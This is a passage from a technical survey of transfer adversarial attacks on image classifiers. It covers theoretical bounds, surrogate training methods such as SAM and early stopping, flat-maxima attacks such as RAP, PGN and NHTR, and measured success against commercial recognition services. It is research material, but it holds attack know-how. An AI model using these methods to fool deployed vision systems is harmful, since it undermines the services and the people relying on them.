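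In a second experiment, on detecting Android malware, the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, so that the app would still work. The results were much the same as on the digits, except for random forests. Forests have no gradients, so the formula does not apply to them, but on the digits most surrogates fooled them with small perturbations. For example, one tree checked whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust on the malware data, where an attack changes only a few features.

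The experiments use two-class problems and linear or fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to large image networks. Lowering complexity changes gradient size, variability and alignment together, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributes. The results are still relevant to claim (c), because stronger regularisation made these models better surrogates and also harder white-box targets.

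### An upper bound on the probability of transfer

The first-order formula describes the loss on one image. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) instead derived bounds on the probability that an attack transfers, and used those bounds to design a training method for groups of networks. Like Zimmer and Karame, they count an attack as transferring only if both networks classify the original image correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly.

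Their bounds assume that neither network's gradient changes by more than β per unit of distance anywhere, which also limits input curvature to β. The upper bound assumes in addition that no gradient is longer than B. For untargeted attacks it is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\le\;\frac{m_s+m_t}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+a_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the two networks' average losses on unaltered images, $a_{\max}$ is the largest alignment at any input, and $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network gives any wrong label on any image in the data distribution.

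1. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. No perturbation can be closer than half that angle to both gradients, so in at least one network the correct label's loss rises by at most εB times this cosine, plus $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ for curvature.
2. That network errs only if the loss of some wrong label falls to the level of the correct label's loss. The wrong label's loss starts at $L_{\min}$ or higher and can fall by at most $\varepsilon B+\beta\varepsilon^2/2$.
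3. The attack can therefore fool both networks only if at least one of them already had a loss on the unaltered image as large as the denominator.
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a value t with probability at most m/t. Adding the probabilities for the two networks gives the bound.

If the denominator is zero or negative, the bound does not apply. If the result is 1 or more, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Both problems are hard to avoid. With ten classes, a network that mislabels an image gives the wrong label a probability of at least 10%, so the loss for that label is at most 2.3. A single such image in the data distribution keeps $L_{\min}$ at or below 2.3. In the starting case above, with 4 as the limit on gradient norms and 0.2 as the largest alignment, the term with B is already 3.55.

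At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a perturbation can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. Every gradient norm would have to stay below about 0.78 for the denominator to be positive, even with no curvature and gradients at right angles.

Alignment also has little influence on this bound. As $a_{\max}$ goes from 0 to 1, the factor in brackets only grows from 1.71 to 2, whereas the first-order increase in loss grows from zero to the full white-box increase.

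### A lower bound

The lower bound needs a measure of how far a perturbation moves along a network's gradient. Call $\delta^\top g/\|g\|_2$ the perturbation's advance, which is at most ε. Yang and colleagues use two constants:

$$c_s=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_s(x+\delta,y')-L_s(x,y)-\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_t=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_t(x+\delta,y')-L_t(x,y)+\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_t(x,y)\|_2}.$$

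An attack that fools the surrogate must have an advance of at least $c_s$ along the surrogate's gradient. An advance of more than $c_t$ along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target on any image. Write q for the probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, $e_s$ and $e_t$ for the networks' error rates on unaltered images, and $a_{\min}$ for the smallest alignment at any input. Then, provided that ε is larger than $c_t$,

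$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge(1-q)-(e_s+e_t)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+q)-c_s(1-q)}{\varepsilon-c_t}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-q)}{\varepsilon-c_t}\sqrt{2-2a_{\min}}.$$

An attack that advances by $c_s$ along the surrogate's gradient must advance by at least $c_s-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2a_{\min}}$ along the target's, because the square root is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity $a_{\min}$. Markov's inequality then limits how often the advance along the target's gradient can fall short of $c_t$.

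This bound is vacuous when it is zero or negative, which can happen even when transfer is certain. Suppose the target is the surrogate itself, the network makes no errors on unaltered images and the attack always succeeds. The probability of transfer is then 1. But $c_s$ is a minimum with an allowance for curvature subtracted, and $c_t$ is a maximum with the same allowance added, so $c_s$ is at most $c_t$. The first fraction is therefore at least 1, and the bound is at most 0.

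If the attack never fails on the surrogate, the bound can be positive only when $c_s$ is larger than $c_t$. This roughly means that the surrogate must be harder to fool on its easiest image than the target is on its hardest. For example, with ε = 0.5, $c_s$ = 0.4, $c_t$ = 0.1, and a 5% error rate in each network, the bound for such an attack is 0.65 if alignment is perfect. It reaches zero when the smallest alignment falls to about 0.86, far above the median of 0.25 that Zimmer and Karame measured.

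For two-class problems, Yang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer that doesn't involve gradients. If both networks have error rates of at most e on unaltered images, and the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − q, then it fools the target with probability at least 1 − q − 2e − ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance between the distributions of unaltered and adversarial images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of images.

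This guarantee is empty under the ordinary assumption that each image has one correct label, which the attack does not change. The set of images that the surrogate mislabels contains at most a share e of the unaltered images and at least a share 1 − q of the adversarial ones, so ρ is at least 1 − q − e. Substituting this into the guarantee reduces it to at most −e.

### Separate constants and local curvature

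Yang and colleagues use the same β for both networks, so their bounds cannot separate the effect of a smoother surrogate from that of a smoother target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restates the lower bound with a constant for each network. It replaces β in $c_s$ with $\overline{\sigma}_s$, the surrogate's largest input curvature at any image from the data distribution, and β in $c_t$ with $\overline{\sigma}_t$, the same quantity for the target. These constants cover only images from the data distribution, so they can be much smaller than a limit that holds everywhere, and researchers can estimate a network's curvature from a sample of images.

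Zimmer and Karame did the same for the upper bound and also separated the gradient limits and the smallest wrong-label losses:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{m_s}{L_{s,\min}-\varepsilon B_s(1+h)-\overline{\sigma}_s\varepsilon^2}+\frac{m_t}{L_{t,\min}-\varepsilon B_t(1+h)-\overline{\sigma}_t\varepsilon^2},\qquad h=\sqrt{\tfrac{1+a_{\max}}{2}}.$$

The paper starts from the bound with shared constants and splits it. That step needs more justification, since a tighter bound does not follow from a looser one. The four-step argument above justifies it if each network keeps its own constants throughout.

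Replacing β with local curvature is harder to justify in both the upper and lower bounds. The proofs need a limit on curvature along the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one, but $\overline{\sigma}$ limits curvature only on the data distribution, and adversarial images generally lie outside it. Both restated bounds would hold if the maximum in $\overline{\sigma}$ also covered every image within the perturbation budget.

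### Why a moving bound proves little

With the other terms held fixed, the formulas respond as follows.

| Quantity that rises | First-order rise in the target's loss | Lower bound on transfer | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | rises | rises | rises |
| Target's gradient norm | rises if alignment is positive | rises if $c_t$ is positive | rises |
| Target's input curvature | no effect | falls | rises |
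| Surrogate's input curvature | no effect | falls | rises |
| Either network's clean error or loss | no effect | falls | rises |

Higher target curvature raises the upper bound by shrinking the denominator of the target's term. It also lowers the lower bound by increasing $c_t$. The bounds move apart, and the true probability can rise or fall between them. For example, if the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound rises from 0.32 to 0.35, a true probability of 0.2 could fall to 0.1 or rise to 0.3.

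These bounds have been interpreted in conflicting ways. Yang and colleagues use the upper bound to argue for making networks smoother to reduce transfer between them. Zhang and colleagues use the lower bound to explain why smoother surrogates can produce attacks that transfer better. Zimmer and Karame state as a proposition that the upper bound falls when the target becomes less smooth, but their formula gives the opposite result when alignment is held fixed. They argue that the training settings that make a target less smooth also reduce its alignment with the surrogate. That could lower the bound, but only if the effect of reduced alignment were larger than the effect of reduced smoothness.

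The upper bound on transfer can rise even when actual transfer falls. Suppose ε is 0.1, both gradient limits are 4, both average losses are 0.2, both smallest wrong-label losses are 2, both curvatures are 5 and the largest alignment is 0.2. The upper bound is then 0.323. Raising the target's curvature to 25 increases the bound to 0.354, and then reducing the largest alignment to 0 lowers it only to 0.345. Actual transfer could still have fallen, because under the first-order formula a step along a gradient at right angles to the target's does not raise the target's loss.

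## Training surrogates with lower curvature

The bounds on transfer are too loose to show whether attacks transfer better from surrogates with lower curvature, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Since 2020, several groups have trained surrogates in different ways, run the same attack on each, and counted how often the resulting images fooled other networks. Attacks on surrogates with lower curvature usually transferred much better. Some transferred worse, and these exceptions help explain the other results.

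### Three meanings of "flat"

Papers on this subject use "flat" and "smooth" in three senses. One is low input curvature, where input curvature is again the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian,

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues average it over a sample of images to get a figure for the whole network.

Weight sharpness concerns changes to the weights while the images stay the same. Writing $\bar L(\theta)$ for the average training loss, it is

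$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\bar L(\theta+v)-\bar L(\theta),$$

which is the most that the training loss can rise if the weights move by a distance of at most ρ.

Finally, a single adversarial image x′ can lie at a flat maximum, where its neighbours have nearly as high a loss on the surrogate as x′ itself. One measure of this is the largest drop in loss within a small radius r,

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{\|u\|_\infty\le r}L(\theta,x'+u,y).$$

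An attacker can look for flat maxima on any network without retraining it, but must change the surrogate's weights to change its input curvature or weight sharpness.

A network's loss can curve sharply with respect to its input but only slightly with respect to its weights. For example, if a model has one weight w, one input x and the loss $\tfrac12(wx-1)^2$, the second derivative of the loss is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. At w = 3 and x = 1/3, the model fits perfectly, and the curvature is 9 in the input and 1/9 in the weight.

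In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) attacked ten ImageNet networks from a ResNet-50 surrogate, with perturbations limited to 4/255. With standard surrogate training and a plain iterative attack, the average success rate was 17.8%. Switching to RAP, an attack that looks for flat maxima, raised it to 26.2%. Keeping the plain attack but training the surrogate for low weight sharpness raised it to 48.8%, and combining the two changes raised it to 56.2%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two gains probably have different causes.

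### Undertrained surrogates

Stopping a surrogate's training early can make its attacks transfer better, and it saves compute. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a copy after each epoch. They then used these copies to attack fully trained targets with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attacks from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so lower figures mean better transfer.

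| Target | I-FGSM, fully trained surrogate | I-FGSM, best earlier epoch | Momentum attack, fully trained surrogate | Momentum attack, best earlier epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-18 | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Choosing the best epoch after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, but probably not by much. For every attack except one, the same epoch was best against all the targets, so an attacker could find it by testing on other networks of their own.

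Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement to two changes in the surrogate. Partway through training, its gradients become more similar to those of other networks, and its input curvature is low at about the same time. Curvature had a local minimum at the best epoch for four of the five architectures. The exception was MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from undertraining. On ImageNet, attacks from a fully trained MobileNetV2 surrogate reduced a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 20.9%, and attacks from an undertrained one reduced it to 21.1%. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, undertraining lowered the target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%.

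Lower curvature can help attacks transfer by removing loss peaks that only the surrogate has. Suppose the target's loss rises by 1 for each unit the attacker moves in some direction, while the surrogate's loss after moving a distance $t$ is $t+0.1\sin(20t)$. An attacker who takes small steps stops at the surrogate's first peak, at $t = 0.105$, so the target's loss rises by only 0.105 even if the attacker is allowed to move 0.5. If the coefficient 0.1 is reduced to 0.04, the surrogate's loss has no peak, so the attacker moves the full 0.5 and raises the target's loss by 0.5. Both surrogates' gradients point the same way as the target's at the original image, but the curvature along the path reaches 40 for the first surrogate and 16 for the second.

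The table contains some evidence for this account. Momentum helps an attack get past small peaks, so it should help less on a surrogate that has few of them. Against the other ResNet-18, momentum lowered accuracy by a further 7 points when the surrogate was fully trained and made no difference when it was taken from the best earlier epoch. Across epochs, the correlation between a surrogate's curvature and the advantage of momentum averaged 0.86.

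"Undertrained" may be a misleading name for these surrogates. Training schedules usually cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at set epochs. Miller and Vosoughi cut it at epochs 30 and 60, and gradient similarity jumped after epoch 30. Gubri and colleagues tested the timing on CIFAR-10 by making a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the cut in each case, although the peak was smaller for the cut at epoch 25. There was no peak without a cut. Under the standard schedule with two cuts, weight sharpness dropped abruptly at each cut and then slowly rose again. The time since the last cut therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of training. Whether the drop in sharpness causes the peak is less clear, since cutting the learning rate also changes other things about the network.

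The same experiments are evidence against an older explanation, that networks first learn robust patterns that other networks share and later learn brittle ones. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on a version of CIFAR-10 altered to contain mostly brittle patterns. If the older explanation were right, transfer from these surrogates should have kept improving as they learned more of the patterns. Instead, transfer peaked and then declined, as it did for surrogates trained on the original images.

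### Training objectives that lower curvature

Computing the full Hessian during training would be too expensive, so researchers penalise something simpler. Input-gradient regularisation adds the size of the loss gradient at each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x_i,y_i)\|_2\Big].$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Jacobian regularisation instead penalises the sensitivity of the network's raw class scores. If $J_\theta(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each pixel value, the objective is

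$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|J_\theta(x_i)\|_F\Big],$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Both penalties contain only first derivatives. To connect them to curvature, Zhang and colleagues approximate the Hessian by the outer product of the gradient with itself, $gg^\top$, whose largest eigenvalue is $\|g\|_2^2$. Under this approximation, a network with small gradients has low curvature.

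The approximation can be a long way off for a single image, as a two-class example shows. Networks such as ResNet-18 are linear within small regions of input space. Let z be the correct class's score minus the other's, and let p be the probability of the correct label. Within one region,

$$\|\nabla_xL\|_2=(1-p)\,\|\nabla_xz\|_2,\qquad \lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2L)=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_xz\|_2^2.$$

If p is 0.9 and $\nabla_xz$ has length 4, the gradient has length 0.4 and the curvature is 1.44, nine times the squared gradient. But halving $\nabla_xz$ halves the gradient and reduces the curvature to 0.36, so the penalties do tend to reduce curvature. These formulas leave out the kinks between regions, where the slope jumps. A network can also lower the input-gradient penalty just by becoming more confident, which shrinks 1 − p. This doesn't lower the Jacobian penalty, which depends only on the scores.

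Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets weight sharpness. Its objective is the worst training loss near the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\bar L(\theta+v).$$

Suppose one setting of the weights has a training loss of 0.05 that rises to 0.60 within the radius ρ, and another has a loss of 0.10 that rises only to 0.15. Standard training favors the first setting because it minimizes the loss at the weights themselves, but SAM favors the second because it minimizes the highest loss within the radius. Finding the nearby weights with the highest loss exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates them at each training step.

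1. Compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction of that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

This needs two gradient computations per step, so training costs about twice as much.

SAM has no penalty on the input, so it lowers input curvature only indirectly. If the first layer multiplies the image x by a weight matrix W, and d is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, then the gradient with respect to the weights is $dx^\top$ and the gradient with respect to the image is $W^\top d$. Anything that makes d small makes both gradients small. Zhang and colleagues found that this indirect effect was real but weak and unstable. The two input penalties lowered input curvature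 much more than SAM did, particularly on CIFAR-10.

### SAM against early stopping

If low sharpness explains why surrogates are best soon after a cut in the learning rate, then training for low sharpness should work even better than stopping at that point. Gubri and colleagues compared the two methods using ResNet-50 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and averaged the results over ten targets on each dataset. They chose the stopping epoch using a separate set of networks, so neither method benefited from seeing the targets.

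| Surrogate's training | Success on ImageNet | Success on CIFAR-10 | Training cost (ImageNet, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, complete | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1, 1 |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77, 0.36 |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4, 8 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2, 2 |

SAM beat early stopping by 28.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10, using an unusually large radius of 0.3. SAM's inventors used 0.05 to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Surrogates trained with that value also beat early stopping, but their attacks transferred less well than those from surrogates trained with 0.3. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the larger radius reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 67.9%, compared with 69.8% for standard training, so better transfer doesn't come simply from a better fit to the data.

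Not all regularisation of the surrogate improves transfer. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with different amounts of weight decay, and attacks transferred best when the surrogate used the same amount as the targets. More weight decay made transfer worse. Demontis and colleagues had found that weight decay made a small neural network a better surrogate in experiments on handwritten digits, but that result does not seem to extend to large CNNs.

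### One attack, many surrogates

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training methods. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the targets were ResNet-50, VGG16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the targets were VGG16, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and Xception. For each method, they trained three surrogates with different random seeds, and they limited the strength of the penalties so that accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 90%. They used PGD attacks, both untargeted and targeted, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

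The table shows average untargeted success rates for part of this comparison. The last column gives the average gradient alignment between a surrogate and a VGG16 target with standard training on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate's training | VGG16, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | VGG16, ImageNette, 8/255 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 70.7% | 28.7% | 0.141 |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% | 43.4% | 13.2% | 0.047 |
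| Small-budget adversarial training | 82.7% | 65.3% | 52.1% | 0.139 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 93.2% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 0.139 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 91.3% | 84.1% | 68.5% | 0.185 |
| SAM | 94.1% | 88.5% | 58.7% | 0.196 |
| SAM and input-gradient regularisation | 95.5% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 0.153 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 96.6% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 0.219 |

Against VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the best surrogate raised the success rate by 25 points without any change to the attack. Adding momentum to the attack while keeping the standard surrogate helped much less, raising the rate only to 75.6%. The advantage of the better surrogates also held when Zhang and colleagues made the images with AutoAttack instead of PGD. Success rates were lower overall, but the surrogates ranked in the same order, from 54.5% with the standard surrogate to 86.2% with SAM and Jacobian regularisation.

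Zhang and colleagues also continued training a finished surrogate at a high learning rate, saved copies along the way and attacked all of them together. This method was already known to help standard surrogates. With a SAM surrogate, standard extra training lowered the attack's success rate against VGG16 from 94.3% to 87.6%, while extra training with SAM raised it to 96.9%. The standard updates had apparently moved the weights out of the flat region that SAM had found.

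Some of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. On ImageNette, the success rate with input-gradient regularisation varied by 14.3 points either way between seeds, so it is unclear whether this method or SAM does better on VGG16. The gain over standard training is much larger than this variation.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how well smoothness and alignment predicted attack success across all their surrogates. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, as the perturbation budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with success fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for alignment and rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for smoothness. This fits the second-order formula, in which curvature matters more as the budget grows. A regression on both factors accounted for about 90% of the variance in success at each budget. But the set included some very poor surrogates, which makes a high correlation easier to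 obtain, and the regression can't show that changing either factor alone would change transfer by the predicted amount.

(Zhang and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof of the lower bound that motivated these experiments. The measured success rates do not depend on it.)

### Why a little adversarial training helps

Adversarial training with a very small budget makes a network a better surrogate, but a large budget makes it a worse one. Zhang and colleagues credit this finding to Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, who in 2021 called it "a little robustness". On ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.05 to 5, all smaller than the $\ell_2$ length of about 12 that an attack at 8/255 can have on images of that size.

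Some of the clearest figures come from commercial image-recognition services run by Baidu, Alibaba and Amazon, to which Zhang and colleagues sent the adversarial images they had made on ImageNette surrogates. These are the untargeted success rates:

| Surrogate's training | Baidu, 8/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 | Amazon, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.0% | 18.6% | 52.2% | 13.4% |
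| Adversarial, budget 1 | 38.2% | 35.0% | 82.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 60.0% | 16.0% |
| SAM and input-gradient regularisation | 54.2% | 55.8% | 93.4% | 28.4% |

To explain the rise, Zhang and colleagues split the adversarial training loss into the ordinary loss on the image and the extra loss that the perturbation causes. If the image lies at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and the extra loss is approximately

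$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Minimising the adversarial loss therefore penalises input curvature, with a weight that grows with the square of the training budget. Most images do not lie exactly at a minimum, so their extra loss also includes a slope term, which training reduces too.

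As the training budget grew, measured curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off because there was little left to remove, while alignment with standard targets fell steadily. Transfer therefore improves at small budgets, where the surrogate becomes much smoother and loses little alignment, but gets worse again at large ones, where it keeps losing alignment and becomes barely any smoother. The two Alibaba columns fit this account. The surrogate with the larger training budget did worse than the standard one at 8/255 and better at 16/255, where curvature should matter more.

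Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data. A surrogate trained on heavily perturbed images learns from a different distribution than the target did, so the two models' gradients point in different directions. Their evidence for this hypothesis is that other changes to the training data also reduced alignment.

The results on the services also give some reason for caution. On Amazon's service at 8/255, untargeted attacks had success rates between 7.8% and 11.4% for every surrogate, so the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. Targeted attacks on that service succeeded more often than untargeted ones, at 23.0% compared with 9.4% for the standard surrogate at 8/255. Targeted attacks are normally much harder, so the two rates probably measure different things.

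### Smoother surrogates that transfer worse

Lowering a surrogate's curvature does not improve every attack. Against DenseNet-121 at a budget of 4/255, input-gradient regularisation reduced the success rate from 70.7% to 63.7%. Adding it to SAM reduced success from 88.5% to 65.4%, even though it lowers input curvature far more than SAM does. At 8/255, the regularisation raised success against the same target from 93.0% to 96.9%. Curvature has little effect at a small budget, so a loss of alignment can outweigh the gain in smoothness.

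Label smoothing replaces the correct label's target probability of 1 with a lower value, such as 0.9, and shares the rest among the other classes. It made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but their attacks transferred much worse than attacks from standard surrogates. Alignment with VGG16 fell from 0.141 to 0.047.

Soft labels can also improve transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) took a trained ImageNet surrogate and trained it for one more epoch to match the probabilities that another network assigns to each image. Attacks from the adjusted surrogate transferred better. In a ResNet-50, the average gradient norm fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on unaltered images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on images altered by PGD. Label smoothing spreads probability evenly across the incorrect classes, while a second network gives more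 of it to classes that resemble the image. This difference may explain why both methods make the surrogate smoother but only Ma and colleagues' method made its attacks transfer better.

A surrogate's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well its attacks transfer. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, produced some of Zhang and colleagues' most accurate CIFAR-10 surrogates. At its strongest setting, it raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.9% but lowered the attack success rate against VGG16 from 71.4% to 15.7%, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

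They suspect that such changes to the training data also make vision transformers worse surrogates. Attacks crafted on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled DenseNet-121 on 37.6% of ImageNet photographs at 16/255, compared with 69.9% for attacks crafted on a version trained with SAM. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the SAM version also lacked the standard model's large-scale pre-training and heavy data augmentation.

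Higher alignment with the target also doesn't guarantee better transfer. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. When the VGG16 target was trained with Mixup, its alignment was 0.160 with a Mixup surrogate and 0.038 with a standard one. But attacks made on the Mixup surrogate fooled the target on 54.4% of images, compared with 69.3% for the standard surrogate. Mixup mostly increased input curvature on CIFAR-10, which could explain the lower success rate.

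No single method was best everywhere. On CIFAR-10, SAM did better than input-gradient regularisation in 22 of 24 comparisons across targets, budgets and attack goals, and better than Jacobian regularisation in 18. On ImageNette, it did worse than Jacobian regularisation in all 24 and worse than input-gradient regularisation in 21. The difference might come from the images or from the training, since Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 surrogates from scratch but fine-tuned existing networks for ImageNette. These results support the rule that regularisation helps if it makes the surrogate smoother without reducing alignment too much. This is narrower than the conclusion of Demontis and colleagues that more strongly regularised models are better surrogates on average.

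### The targets stay the same

Each of these comparisons changes the surrogate and keeps the target's weights fixed. They are therefore strong evidence for claim (a), that better transfer attacks lower measured accuracy, but for claim (c) they provide evidence only about the surrogate. To test whether low curvature also makes a network harder to attack, researchers need to lower the target's curvature, as the CURE method does, and then run white-box attacks on it.

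Zhang and colleagues trained a few targets differently, but they tested these only with transfer attacks, and the results depended heavily on the surrogate. When the target was a VGG16 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, attacks from a standard surrogate succeeded on 22.5% of images, while attacks from a surrogate trained in the same way as the target succeeded on 69.6%.

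## Searching for adversarial examples in flat regions

Several newer attacks leave the surrogate's weights alone and look for flat maxima, adversarial images whose neighbours also have high loss on the surrogate.

These attacks are based on the guess that the target's loss is roughly the surrogate's loss with its peaks moved a little. If so, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak, while an image on a broad plateau has high loss on both networks.

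### A peak and a plateau

Suppose the attacker moves an image by a distance t between 0 and 1 in a single direction, and the surrogate's loss is

$$L_s(t)=\max\{\,5-500(t-0.3)^2,\;\;4-10(t-0.7)^2,\;\;0\,\}.$$

This curve has a narrow peak of height 5 at t = 0.3 and a broad one of height 4 at t = 0.7. Let the target's loss be the same curve moved to the right by a distance s. The target's loss at the two places is then:

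| Attacker's choice | s = 0 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak, t = 0.3 | 5.00 | 4.80 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| Broad peak, t = 0.7 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.90 |

An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss selects t = 0.3. If the target makes an error whenever its loss is above 2, t = 0.3 fails when s is 0.1, while t = 0.7 still works. The narrow peak at t = 0.3 is the better choice until s reaches about 0.045, so the flat region is better only if the networks differ enough.

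Flatness is also useless without a high loss. At t = 0, the unaltered image, the curve is perfectly flat but the loss is 0. The example assumes that the target has both peaks. If the target's loss were low everywhere near t = 0.7, the attack there would fail no matter how flat the surrogate's peak was.

### Two ways to look for flat maxima

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) introduced RAP, which scores an image by the lowest loss among its neighbours:

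$$\max_{x'\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\;\min_{\|u\|_\infty\le\xi}L(\theta,x'+u,y).$$

In the example, with ξ = 0.1, the score is 1.5 at the narrow peak and 3.9 at the broad one, so RAP would choose the broad one. These scores are also the target's losses at s = 0.1. If the target's loss is a shifted copy, RAP maximises the target's lowest loss over all shifts of at most ξ.

Each round of RAP takes several small steps from the current adversarial image to lower the loss, computes the gradient at the low-loss point it reaches, and applies that gradient to the image it started from. Because these steps take a lot of computation, a "late-start" version runs a plain attack first and adds them once the loss is fairly high. MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), is a later variant that averages the loss over a small region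 around the low-loss point.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalised steep slopes instead:

$$\max_{x'\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\max_{\|u\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x'+u,y)\|_2\Big].$$

The penalty has to include neighbouring points because the slope is zero at the top of every smooth peak, narrow or broad. In the example, the slope within 0.05 of the top reaches 50 on the narrow peak and only 1 on the broad peak.

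The PGN attack uses random neighbours because finding the steepest one would take too long. It also avoids computing the Hessian H, which appears in the derivative of the gradient norm.

1. Pick a random neighbour of the current image and compute the gradient g there.
2. Move a short distance α downhill from that neighbour and compute the gradient g* at the new point.
3. The penalised objective has the gradient $g-\lambda Hg/\|g\|$. Since $Hg/\|g\|\approx(g-g^*)/\alpha$, this is about $(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha})\,g+\tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,g^*$.
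4. Average the result over 20 neighbours, add momentum and move the image.

Ge and colleagues set λ/α to 0.5, so PGN averages the two gradients. Like RAP, it steps downhill and uses the gradient at the new point. The neighbours can be up to 48/255 from the current image, but the budget is 16/255, so the "local" region is wider than the region the attacker may search.

### Penalising the Hessian trace

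In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (ICCV 2025), Long, Tian and colleagues penalise curvature itself. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which adds up the curvature in all directions. At a maximum the loss curves downwards, so the trace is negative, and it is more negative at a sharper peak. In the example, the second derivative is −1000 at the narrow peak and −20 at the broad one. Long and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the trace to the loss, because subtracting it would reward sharp peaks. This is why they call the method negative Hessian trace regularisation (NHTR).

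A photograph with 268,203 pixel values has a Hessian with about 72 billion entries, so the attacker has to estimate the trace. The first step is Hutchinson's estimator, which uses random vectors v with independent standard normal entries:

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top Hv\big].$$

This works because the product of two different entries of v averages 0 and the square of one entry averages 1, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the average. If H is a 2-by-2 matrix with −1000 and −20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, v = (1, 1) gives −1020 and v = (0.5, −2) gives −330. The average over many draws approaches −1020, the sum of the diagonal entries.

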